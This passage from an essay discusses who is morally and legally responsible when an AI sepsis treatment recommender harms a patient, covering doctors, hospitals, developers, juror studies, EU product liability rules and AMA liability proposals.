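Developers and safety engineers have similar difficulties. Developers only partly understand what the program will have to do on the ward, and safety engineers struggle to estimate the risk there, let alone reduce it. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral responsibility for the program's decisions. They want judgements of responsibility to include both groups, and they think the traditional idea of responsibility needs updating.

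### The dilemma

A natural reply is that the software only advises, so the doctor remains responsible. Habli and colleagues answer with a dilemma, which runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors who receive a recommendation either work out the treatment themselves or accept the advice blindly.
2. If they work it out themselves, they spend the time anyway, and the software adds little.
3. If they accept the advice blindly, they have even less control and understanding.
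4. So the software either adds little or undermines the responsibility that the doctor's final decision was supposed to secure.

The first step of the argument is the weakest, because doctors can partly check the program's advice. They can see whether the blood pressure shown by the program matches the monitor, whether the dose is extreme, and whether the patient has a problem that the program cannot detect. These checks are quicker than choosing a dose themselves, and they catch some serious errors. In a simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped most of the unsafe recommendations.

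Partial checking will often miss a dose that is only moderately wrong, so it makes doctors responsible for accepting plainly dangerous advice, but not for every subtle error. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) take a similar view in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*. They think it is fair to blame a doctor who follows a glaringly dangerous recommendation, but unfair to put all the blame on one who could not reasonably have detected the mistake.

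The software may also help doctors who have already made up their minds by prompting them to reconsider. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose using diagnostic software this way, with the doctor making a diagnosis first and consulting another doctor if the software disagrees. They warn that doctors might look at the software's answer first and fit their own to it, which developers could prevent with a program that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

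This rule suits diagnoses better than doses. Judging by the AI Clinician's external test, a second doctor would have to review nearly two-thirds of fluid decisions, so a hospital would need to reserve the rule for large differences in dose. Jongsma and Sand's reply to Kempt and Nagel explains that the rule rests partly on the idea that disagreement increases the burden of proof. But agreement between the doctor and the program is weak evidence if the program learned from doctors with the same habits.

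Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, object that making a decision before seeing the software's recommendation helps the doctor only when the two match. When they differ, the doctor faces the same dilemma. That is true, but the doctor has at least learned which patient may need more thought.

It is also questionable whether relying on something doctors cannot examine always undermines their responsibility. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, discuss the philosopher Alex London's argument that much of medicine is already opaque, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work and often cannot fully explain their overall impression of a patient. Lang and colleagues reply that this argument assumes the existing opacity is acceptable.

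When doctors rely on something they cannot fully explain, they usually have other grounds for trusting it. Laboratories can check a blood test against samples with known values, trials can show that a poorly understood drug works, and a colleague can answer questions. Sepsis recommenders currently offer none of these grounds. If a large trial showed that patients survived more often when doctors used one, doctors could follow it responsibly without knowing how it works, though they would still need to look for signs that a particular patient was an exception. Following a recommender is therefore hardest to justify while such evidence is missing.

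### A patient with too much fluid

Suppose that, as in the situation Habli and colleagues describe, the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia is visibly overloaded with fluid on her third night in intensive care. Her blood pressure is low, and the program recommends 600 mL of fluid over four hours. Her legs are swollen and her lungs crackle, but the program has no data on either. It also has no record of the water she loses through sweat and breath, so its advice reflects the typical losses of similar patients. Her fever has gone, and she is losing less than they did. The doctor accepts the advice, and by morning she needs a ventilator because of fluid in her lungs.

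| | Could have known | Could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | That she was swollen, from a brief examination | Withheld the fluid, or asked a senior colleague |
| Hospital | That the program gives such advice, from a silent run that compared its doses with bedside findings | Trained staff to look for swelling, required an examination before large doses, and provided enough doctors at night |
| Developer | That none of the program's inputs records swelling or unmeasured losses | Asked the doctor about swelling before showing a dose, or limited further fluid for patients who had already had a lot |

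Suppose a doctor gives a patient fluid because the program recommended it, and the fluid harms her. If she was visibly swollen and he had time to examine her but did not, he is to blame, because he could have seen the swelling and withheld the fluid. If he was dealing with another emergency, and the hospital had cut its night staff because it had bought the program, much of the blame belongs to the managers. If she had no swelling or crackles yet, he could not reasonably have known the fluid would harm her, and blame depends on what the hospital and developer had done about a known weakness in the program.

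Smith and colleagues would hold the developer responsible if it acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The company chose to sell the program, and researchers had published descriptions of this hazard by 2020. A warning to check for swelling would reduce the company's share of the blame but not remove it, because it can also foresee that tired doctors will sometimes miss things.

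Smith and colleagues illustrate foreseeability with a pneumonia program that no hospital ever used. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A doctor who trusted the program might have sent one of them home. Smith and colleagues argue that the doctor and the developer could then share responsibility. Sepsis recommenders learn from records with the same kind of confounding, so their developers could hardly call a similar error unforeseeable.

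### When nobody seems to be at fault

A patient may be harmed even though the doctor examined her carefully and found nothing, the hospital had enough staff, and the developer had tested for every hazard it could reasonably foresee. Some philosophers see a *responsibility gap* in such cases, where it seems that someone should take responsibility for the harm, but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

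Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that people cannot control or predict machines that change their own rules during use, and so cannot be responsible for what those machines do. His argument applies poorly to the AI Clinician, whose table of 750 recommendations, one for each patient state, stays the same until somebody replaces it. Its developers could inspect every recommendation before release, but they could not foresee every patient who would fall into each state, so a narrower responsibility gap might remain.

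Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, shows that the answer depends on what "responsible" means. He discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, but should still apologise and explain what happened. Similarly, a doctor has a duty to protect patients and owes the woman an explanation, even if a good explanation clears him. There is no gap in responsibility if it means answering for what happened, though there may be one if it means blame. But medicine has always had harms for which nobody was to blame.

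Lang and colleagues believe the gaps are real and want people to fill them voluntarily. Hospitals and their staff would explain the software's advice to patients and answer for past harm, while developers would anticipate errors and stop them from recurring. They acknowledge that it seems unfair to burden doctors who did the right thing by following accurate software. They reply that everyone involved chose to build, buy or use a program that they knew would sometimes be wrong, and that sharing the burden makes it lighter.

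These tasks cannot be divided so neatly for a sepsis recommender, because staff can explain a dose only if the developer gives them the means to, and the developer needs the hospital's records to anticipate local errors.

### Doctors as liability sinks

In practice, people may blame the doctor whatever philosophers conclude. Lawton and colleagues argue in their 2024 article that doctors could become *liability sinks*, absorbing liability for harm that other people's decisions helped to cause. The doctor can only accept or replace the software's recommendation, but answers for the result. Smith and colleagues make the moral version of this argument, using the existing term *moral crumple zone* to describe a doctor who takes the blame and so protects the developer.

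Lawton and colleagues compare the doctor to a driver whose car hands back control less than a second before a crash. The comparison is only partly fair, because doctors usually have at least a few minutes to consider a dose, but they often lack a way to tell whether the advice is wrong. Smith and colleagues describe a no-win position in which the developer tells doctors to double-check the software but also tells them it can find things they would miss. Doctors can then be at fault for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice.

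Errors can harm doctors psychologically as well as financially. Some develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Learning from the error can help them recover, but Lawton and colleagues point out that learning is harder when nobody can explain what the software did. They expect many doctors to switch the software off.

One objection is that being in charge means taking final responsibility, and senior doctors already answer for decisions based on other people's advice. Smith and colleagues reply that this assumes the doctor can spot the error. Their reply is strong for subtle mistakes but weak for the swollen patient, because the doctor could have spotted that error just by looking.

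*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports a study in which 21 British clinicians held simulated consultations about insulin or caesarean sections. Actors played the patients, and the researchers scripted the software's output, which sometimes contradicted clinical guidance. Every clinician expected to be liable if the patient came to harm, and the actors also held the clinician responsible most often. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted a physician behind every decision, while physicians noted that they do not control how the software works. These studies show who people expect to be blamed, which may differ from who is morally responsible.

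### Sharing responsibility or changing the screen

Smith and colleagues want developers, doctors and hospitals to share responsibility according to what each did in a particular case. They want the criteria settled before anyone uses the software, and they suggest a common insurance fund to compensate patients. The software company would be responsible as a group, because it would be nearly impossible to trace a bad recommendation to one programmer.

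Sharing responsibility can also make it easier for everyone to blame someone else. Bleher and Braun (2022) argue in *Diffused responsibility* that decision-support software already spreads responsibility across several people, leaving several plausible ways to assign it. Naming in advance who must do each task would reduce this problem. If the developer has agreed in writing to test the program on swollen patients and does not, investigators can see who failed without arguing about percentages of blame.

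The other proposal is to remove the recommendation. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the software display the predicted effects of each treatment, or the most relevant data, instead. For sepsis, the screen might show the expected blood pressure after each of several fluid doses. Clinicians in the British study generally preferred a version that gave information such as risk figures without a recommendation.

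Smith and colleagues object that doctors cannot examine opaque probabilities any better than opaque recommendations. This is a serious problem for predicted survival, which would come from the same confounded records as the recommended dose. Doctors can check blood pressure predictions more easily, because they can see within hours whether the prediction for the chosen dose was right, and they can learn when to distrust the software. But the doctor would still not have learned about the woman's swollen legs from these predictions.

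Information also takes time to read, and some clinicians in the British study complained about having too much of it. Their consultations were calmer than the treatment of septic shock, where the patient is often too ill to discuss the options. Leaving out the recommendation might therefore protect doctors from blame without helping patients.

Lawton and colleagues (2025) advise hospitals to avoid recommendations only until product liability law changes. Their advice is therefore based partly on who would have to pay, not only on who would deserve the blame.

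## Legal liability of doctors, hospitals and developers

A patient who seeks compensation after a bad recommendation can usually bring two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, she argues that a doctor, a hospital or a company was careless. In a product liability claim, she argues that the software was defective, and in some legal systems she can win without showing that anyone was careless.

### What the patient has to prove

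Negligence has four elements. The defendant must have owed the patient a *duty* of care, which is rarely disputed when a doctor treats a patient in intensive care. The defendant must have *breached* that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the care the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same circumstances. The breach must have *caused* an injury. There must also be *damage* for a court to compensate, such as death, disability or lost earnings, so a near miss gives the patient no claim even if the doctor was careless.

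*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) describes the same basic structure in US and German malpractice law, with the burden of proof generally on the patient. But American patients and doctors each hire their own experts, and a lay jury typically decides whom to believe, while German courts appoint an independent expert whose opinion often settles the case.

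Courts traditionally judged doctors by the custom of their profession. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) points out that some US jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. This standard leaves more room for departures from custom. English courts generally do not find doctors negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion has a logical basis. A guideline is good evidence of the standard of care in all these systems, but a doctor can depart from it without being negligent.

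Under US product liability law, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a claim about a treatment recommender would mostly concern its design or warnings.

### A recommendation to start vasopressin early

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia is now in septic shock. She has been on a steady dose of 0.12 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute for three hours. The program recommends adding vasopressin immediately. The doctor does so, and over the next two days the woman's fingers turn black from lack of blood. Surgeons amputate three of them.

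Experts could disagree about whether starting so early was a breach. The woman's expert could argue that her norepinephrine dose was neither rising, as the 2026 guideline's advice requires, nor close to the guideline panel's median of 0.3, and could cite the VASSPR trial. The doctor's expert could reply that the guideline's advice is only conditional and that doctors at the California hospitals in OVISS started at a median dose of 0.14. An English court might well accept those hospitals as a responsible body of opinion. In an American court, the jury would have to choose between the experts.

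If the court decides that starting at 0.12 was outside standard care, the doctor's position depends on whether she followed the advice and whether the advice was right. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through the eight possible combinations under US law:

| Advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for this patient | No injury | Injury, doctor liable |
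| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Injury, doctor not liable | No injury |
| Nonstandard care, right for this patient | No injury | Injury, doctor not liable |
| Nonstandard care, wrong for this patient | Injury, doctor liable | No injury |

The bottom row shows the case of the woman who lost her fingers. If the doctor had rejected the advice and the patient had needed early vasopressin, the doctor would not have been liable, because waiting was standard care. The doctor is liable in only two of the eight combinations, and in both her departure from standard care harmed the patient.

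Doctors therefore have a legal incentive to use software only to confirm what they already planned to do. According to MedTech Dive's summary of the article, patients may then miss out where the software is better than a human. That loss would be especially large with a sepsis recommender, since its developers hope to improve on usual practice.

The scheme assumes that someone eventually finds out whether the advice was right, which seldom happens in septic shock because a patient can die after the best treatment or survive after a poor one. If the doctor rejects the advice and the woman dies, her family would have to show that waiting breached the doctor's duty of care and that early vasopressin would have saved her. Their best evidence that the drug would have saved her would be OVISS, but the defence could attribute its result to confounding.

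*Augmentation or erosion* warns that a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. This is most plausible when the software points out standard care that the doctor has overlooked. For example, a doctor who dismisses a recommendation to treat a blood pressure of 50 would have trouble explaining why.

The standard of care can also change. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that failing to use medical AI is not yet negligent because its use is not yet customary. Dr. Jha, a radiology researcher quoted by MDedge, gives the example of software that finds blood clots in the lungs. If using it became standard, a doctor who missed a clot without using it could be at legal risk. Similarly, if a large trial showed that a sepsis recommender saved lives, its advice to start vasopressin early could become standard care, and ignoring that advice could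 become a breach.

### Proving that the advice caused the harm

Courts in the United States and England ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury. The family of a patient who died of septic shock will find it difficult to prove that it did.

Suppose 40 of every 100 similar patients die under usual care, and following the program's bad advice raises this to 45. Of the 45 deaths, 40 would have happened anyway. The chance that the advice caused a particular death is

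(0.45 − 0.40) / 0.45 = 0.11

or 11%, far below the 50% the family needs to exceed. In general, this chance is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the bad advice divided by the risk without it. The family needs an RR above 2. If 40% of patients die anyway, the advice would have to kill so many others that mortality exceeded 80%.

The formula assumes that the advice did not save anyone. If the advice killed 15 patients in 100 and saved 10 others, mortality would still rise by only five points, but the advice would have caused 15 of the 45 deaths, or 33%. This is quite possible with a drug that helps some patients and harms others, and an expert could not detect it from mortality figures alone. Evidence about the individual patient may help more. If her blood pressure was recovering and then collapsed minutes after a large dose change, an expert could reasonably put the chance that the advice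 caused her death well above 11%.

The lost fingers would be easier to attribute. If 1% of similar patients lose fingers on norepinephrine alone and 3% do after early vasopressin, there is a two-thirds chance that the vasopressin caused the injury. The defence would reply that this woman was sicker than average and that severe shock and norepinephrine can both cause the same injury.

Some legal systems relax the test. Many US states let families claim for a lost chance of survival. In the first example, the woman's chance fell from 60% to 55%. If full compensation were $1 million, her family might receive 5% of it, or $50,000, which might not cover the cost of the expert witnesses. English courts do not generally allow such claims in clinical negligence. German law reverses the burden of proof on causation if the doctor made a gross error, but starting vasopressin somewhat early would probably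 not count as one.

Negligence claims therefore give patients little protection against a program that is moderately wrong for many of them. If 1,000 patients received the bad advice in the first example, 450 would die, 50 more than under usual care. Perhaps none of the 450 families could prove that their relative would have survived under usual care.

A patient suing the developer also has to show that the recommendation influenced the doctor. If the doctor would have started vasopressin anyway, the program's defect made no difference. Doctors may not know how far a recommendation swayed them, and after an injury they have an obvious reason to stress its influence. A hospital that has doctors enter their own dose before seeing the program's would have much better evidence of that influence.

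### How jurors and medical experts judge the doctor

Price and colleagues worked out what courts should do under existing doctrine, but jurors may reach different conclusions. Although most claims settle before trial, the settlement depends partly on what each side expects a jury to decide.

Tobia and colleagues tested the scheme in March 2020 with an online sample chosen to represent US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system, which had all the necessary approvals, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Of the 2,060 people who finished, 1,356 remained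 after exclusions, nearly all for failed comprehension checks. The results were similar with everyone included.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German university hospitals. They recruited physicians because German courts rely so heavily on medical experts. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

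| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The German physicians' 6.07 appears in the article as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

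The last two rows correspond to the vasopressin case. Under the 2019 scheme, a doctor should be liable for following the nonstandard advice but not for rejecting it. However, participants in the 2020 study rated following it as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and none of the three groups in the later study showed a significant difference. Every group rated rejecting standard advice lowest.

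Tacconelli and colleagues call the responses to following and rejecting nonstandard advice statistically equivalent. Their equivalence margin was half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.71-point penalty that US adults in the same study imposed for rejecting standard advice. The estimate for US adults is more precise than the margin suggests, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.1 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.36 in favour of following it. For the German physicians, the interval extended to 0.67 in favour of following, so the estimate of their views is less certain.

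Both research teams conclude that people judge doctors by two factors, whether the doctor followed the software and whether the doctor gave standard care. In the 2020 study, 77% of participants rated both factors at or above the midpoint in importance. The first factor alone explains the physicians' results at least as well. Physicians rated accepting the software's advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, and the size of that preference did not depend significantly on whether the advice was standard.

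Tobia and colleagues predicted that jurors would favour accepting AI advice more strongly as its use spread, but the preference was weaker in the later of the two US studies. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71, and the advantage of following nonstandard advice fell from 0.54 to 0.13. Public opinion may not have changed, because the studies used different question wording and samples, but a lawyer should not rely on the larger 2020 figures.

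The design favours doctors who follow the software in one respect. Every patient came to harm, so a doctor who rejected the advice had always rejected correct advice, while one who accepted it had been misled. Participants may have been responding to that difference as much as to the use of AI. Every version also included the software, so the experiments cannot show whether using a recommender raises or lowers a doctor's risk overall.

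A malpractice trial over sepsis treatment would differ from the later study in other ways too. Participants learned that causation was not in dispute, but it may be the main issue in a septic shock case. They also heard no expert witnesses, who could have explained how far a fivefold chemotherapy dose departs from normal practice. The cancer system in the story was approved and routinely used, but no sepsis recommender is both. A patient's lawyer could tell the jury that the doctor had followed a program that nobody had shown to help patients.

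### Decided cases and early claims

In a 2024 review for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha looked at US court cases about injuries involving software. Few concerned AI, so they drew lessons from older kinds of software. They describe three groups of claims: those about faulty software for managing care, such as medication systems; those about doctors' reliance on software when making decisions; and those about software inside devices such as surgical robots. Claims about a sepsis recommender belong in the second group, where the usual defendant is the doctor.

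A wrongful death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023. The developer was not held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Developers of sepsis recommenders could make the same argument, since they generally leave the final decision to a doctor too. The argument is weaker for a dosing program than for a screening tool, because a doctor can check a reassuring heart result by ordering another test, but no test would confirm that a vasopressor dose is right.

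*Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. NHS hospitals normally pay the damages for their employees' negligence, so for a hospital doctor a referral may be a greater personal threat than a claim.

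According to the review, doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than the software's output, and should record those grounds. In the vasopressin case, the note "program advised vasopressin" would be a poor defence. A better note would be "pressure 58 despite fluid, lactate rising, hands warm", which would also have required the doctor to check the patient's hands.

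### Hospitals that choose, require or neglect software

A hospital that employs doctors and nurses is usually liable for their negligence, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be liable for its own negligence. This direct liability matters most in the United States, where many hospital doctors are not employees.

A hospital might be negligent in *choosing* the vasopressin program if it bought the program without checking how it performed on local patients. It might be negligent in *requiring* the program if it disciplined doctors who departed from the program's advice, or left them too little time to examine patients. It might be negligent in *monitoring* the program if nurses had reported several cases of blackened fingers and nobody had looked for a pattern. The patient would still have to show that better conduct by the hospital would have prevented her injury. For instance,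 a silent run might not have revealed a harm that affects two extra patients in 100.

In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen argue that hospitals should carry most of the liability. They propose *enterprise liability*, which would make a hospital broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system, so that patients would not have to work out which employee or department was at fault. They reason that medical AI performs very differently from place to place, and that hospitals are in a good position to adapt and monitor it. The false zeros in PRECISE support this argument, since only people with access to the local record system could have discovered them.

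Price and Cohen make an exception for developers who keep secret the information hospitals need to do this work. They think liability should then shift to the developer. For a sepsis recommender, that information would include how the program fills in missing measurements, what reward it learned from and which patients were in its training data. A small hospital might have all this information but no one who could use it. Enterprise liability would give such a hospital a good reason not to buy the program, which may be the right result.

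Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. Hospitals and developers both have a point, since a developer can compare hundreds of hospitals but cannot examine their patients.

### Claims against the developer

In many US states, a patient who blames a product's design has to show that a safer alternative was feasible. For a vasopressin recommender, the patient's expert might find one in published research. If the program had learned from a reward like the one in OVISS, the expert could argue that the reward biased it towards vasopressin. The safer alternative might be a different reward, or a hard limit that blocked early vasopressin in patients with poor circulation in their hands. The expert would still have to show that the alternative would have changed the advice for this patient,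 and would need access to the program to do so.

The patient could also argue that the company failed to warn of the risk. Under US law, companies that sell prescription drugs and medical devices usually have to warn the doctor, not the patient, so a company can defend itself by showing that its manual mentioned the risk. Listing more dangers in the manual strengthens this defence, even though a busy doctor is unlikely to remember them all.

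Federal approval may block some claims, a problem known as *pre-emption*. *Medical AI and tort liability* (Cohen, Slottje and Gerke, 2024) includes it in a survey of the law. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design or warnings of a device with premarket approval. Devices that the FDA cleared because they resemble older ones get much less protection. A company might therefore accept a harder approval process partly to reduce its risk of being sued.

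Contracts can change who pays. In an *indemnity* clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a jury awards the woman $2 million and assigns 30% of the responsibility to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 40% to the developer. The hospital pays $1.2 million for itself and its employee, and the developer owes $800,000. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, it would pay the whole $2 million. Its insurer might refuse to cover the extra $800,000, because some policies exclude losses a hospital takes on by contract.

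A clause requiring the hospital to indemnify the developer does not normally prevent the patient from suing the developer, but it removes much of the developer's financial reason to prevent the injury. A hospital should try to limit any indemnity to its own mistakes, such as using the program on excluded patients, and ask the developer to cover design defects. Small hospitals may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

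### The new European product liability rules

The European Union is about to make claims against developers easier. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless they are later substantially modified.

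The new directive expressly counts software by itself as a product, a point lawyers disagreed about under the old rules. The patient has to show that the software was defective and caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court can consider how the product learns after sale and what uses the company could have foreseen.

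Several provisions would help the woman who lost her fingers:

- **Evidence.** If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the program was defective.
- **Safety law.** The court must also presume a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, she would have to rely mainly on medical device law for this.
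- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company proves otherwise.
- **Shared fault.** The doctor's own carelessness does not reduce what the company owes her, though national law may let the company recover part of it from the hospital.

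These presumptions address the opacity of software better than the difficulty of proving causation in a disease that kills many patients anyway. If the advice raised mortality from 40% to 45%, the chance that it caused a particular death would be about 11%, even if the program's workings were completely transparent. National courts will have to decide what "likely" means, but 11% would hardly fit any ordinary meaning of the word.

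The company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The directive lets member states restrict this defence, so the result may differ between countries. The defence would be weak for the best-known faults of sepsis recommenders, because researchers have published warnings about confounding since 2018. The company can also be liable for a defect that arose after it sold the program, if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

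Under the same rules, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use can count as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the program on its own patients' data without the company's involvement might therefore take on the company's liability. Hospitals should agree with the company in advance on who controls any retraining.

National law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the European Parliament failed to make progress on it. The withdrawal matters less for treatment recommenders than for automated systems because the proposal, according to its preamble, did not need to cover cases in which AI only gave advice and a person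 then made the decision.

Great Britain still uses a 1987 statute based on the old European rules, and how it treats standalone software remains uncertain. Lawton and colleagues advised avoiding recommendations until product liability law changes, so their advice still applies to British hospitals.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published the framework for dividing liability for clinical AI that Muoio describes. It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnity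 clauses that protect vendors, according to Bruce (2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

The AMA holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. In the vasopressin case, this principle would make the developer liable for a faulty reward, the hospital for a missing lactate result that its system recorded as normal, and the doctor for failing to notice that the patient's fingers were already pale.

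In November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. Bettelheim reports one of the AMA's examples, in which software makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the doctor cannot verify the inputs.

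The example is persuasive, but "as intended" would be difficult to apply. Suppose the manual for the vasopressin program tells doctors to examine the patient's hands before every dose. If a doctor skips this step, the company can say she did not use the program as intended, and she loses her protection. Companies would have a strong incentive to write long lists of such checks. If courts read the phrase generously, a doctor could accept dangerous advice without thinking and still be immune. Doctors' own checks can stop most plainly dangerous doses, as in the simulation by Festor and colleagues, so the law should not give doctors less reason to check.

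Protecting doctors from liability could also leave patients worse off. If the doctor were immune, the developer protected by federal approval and the hospital not negligent, the woman would receive nothing. Compulsory liability insurance would not help, because an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by protecting doctors only where the patient has a workable claim against somebody else.

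Others would leave more of the liability with doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US physicians, published principles that would make the physician solely liable for harm, according to the AMA's Ehrenfeld in Law360. He objected that liability should be shared. Under a rule of sole liability, patients would easily know whom to sue, but the rule would give developers no reason to fix a faulty reward.

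AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is resisting related demands for more oversight. It has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That argument is of little help to the maker of a vasopressor recommender, because such a product is plainly high-risk.

In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that for now healthcare providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He describes a standoff between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for systems that act more independently. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance. Renewing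 a stable patient's prescription is much safer than adjusting vasopressors in septic shock, so insurers would probably want far more evidence before covering a sepsis recommender at a price its developer could afford.
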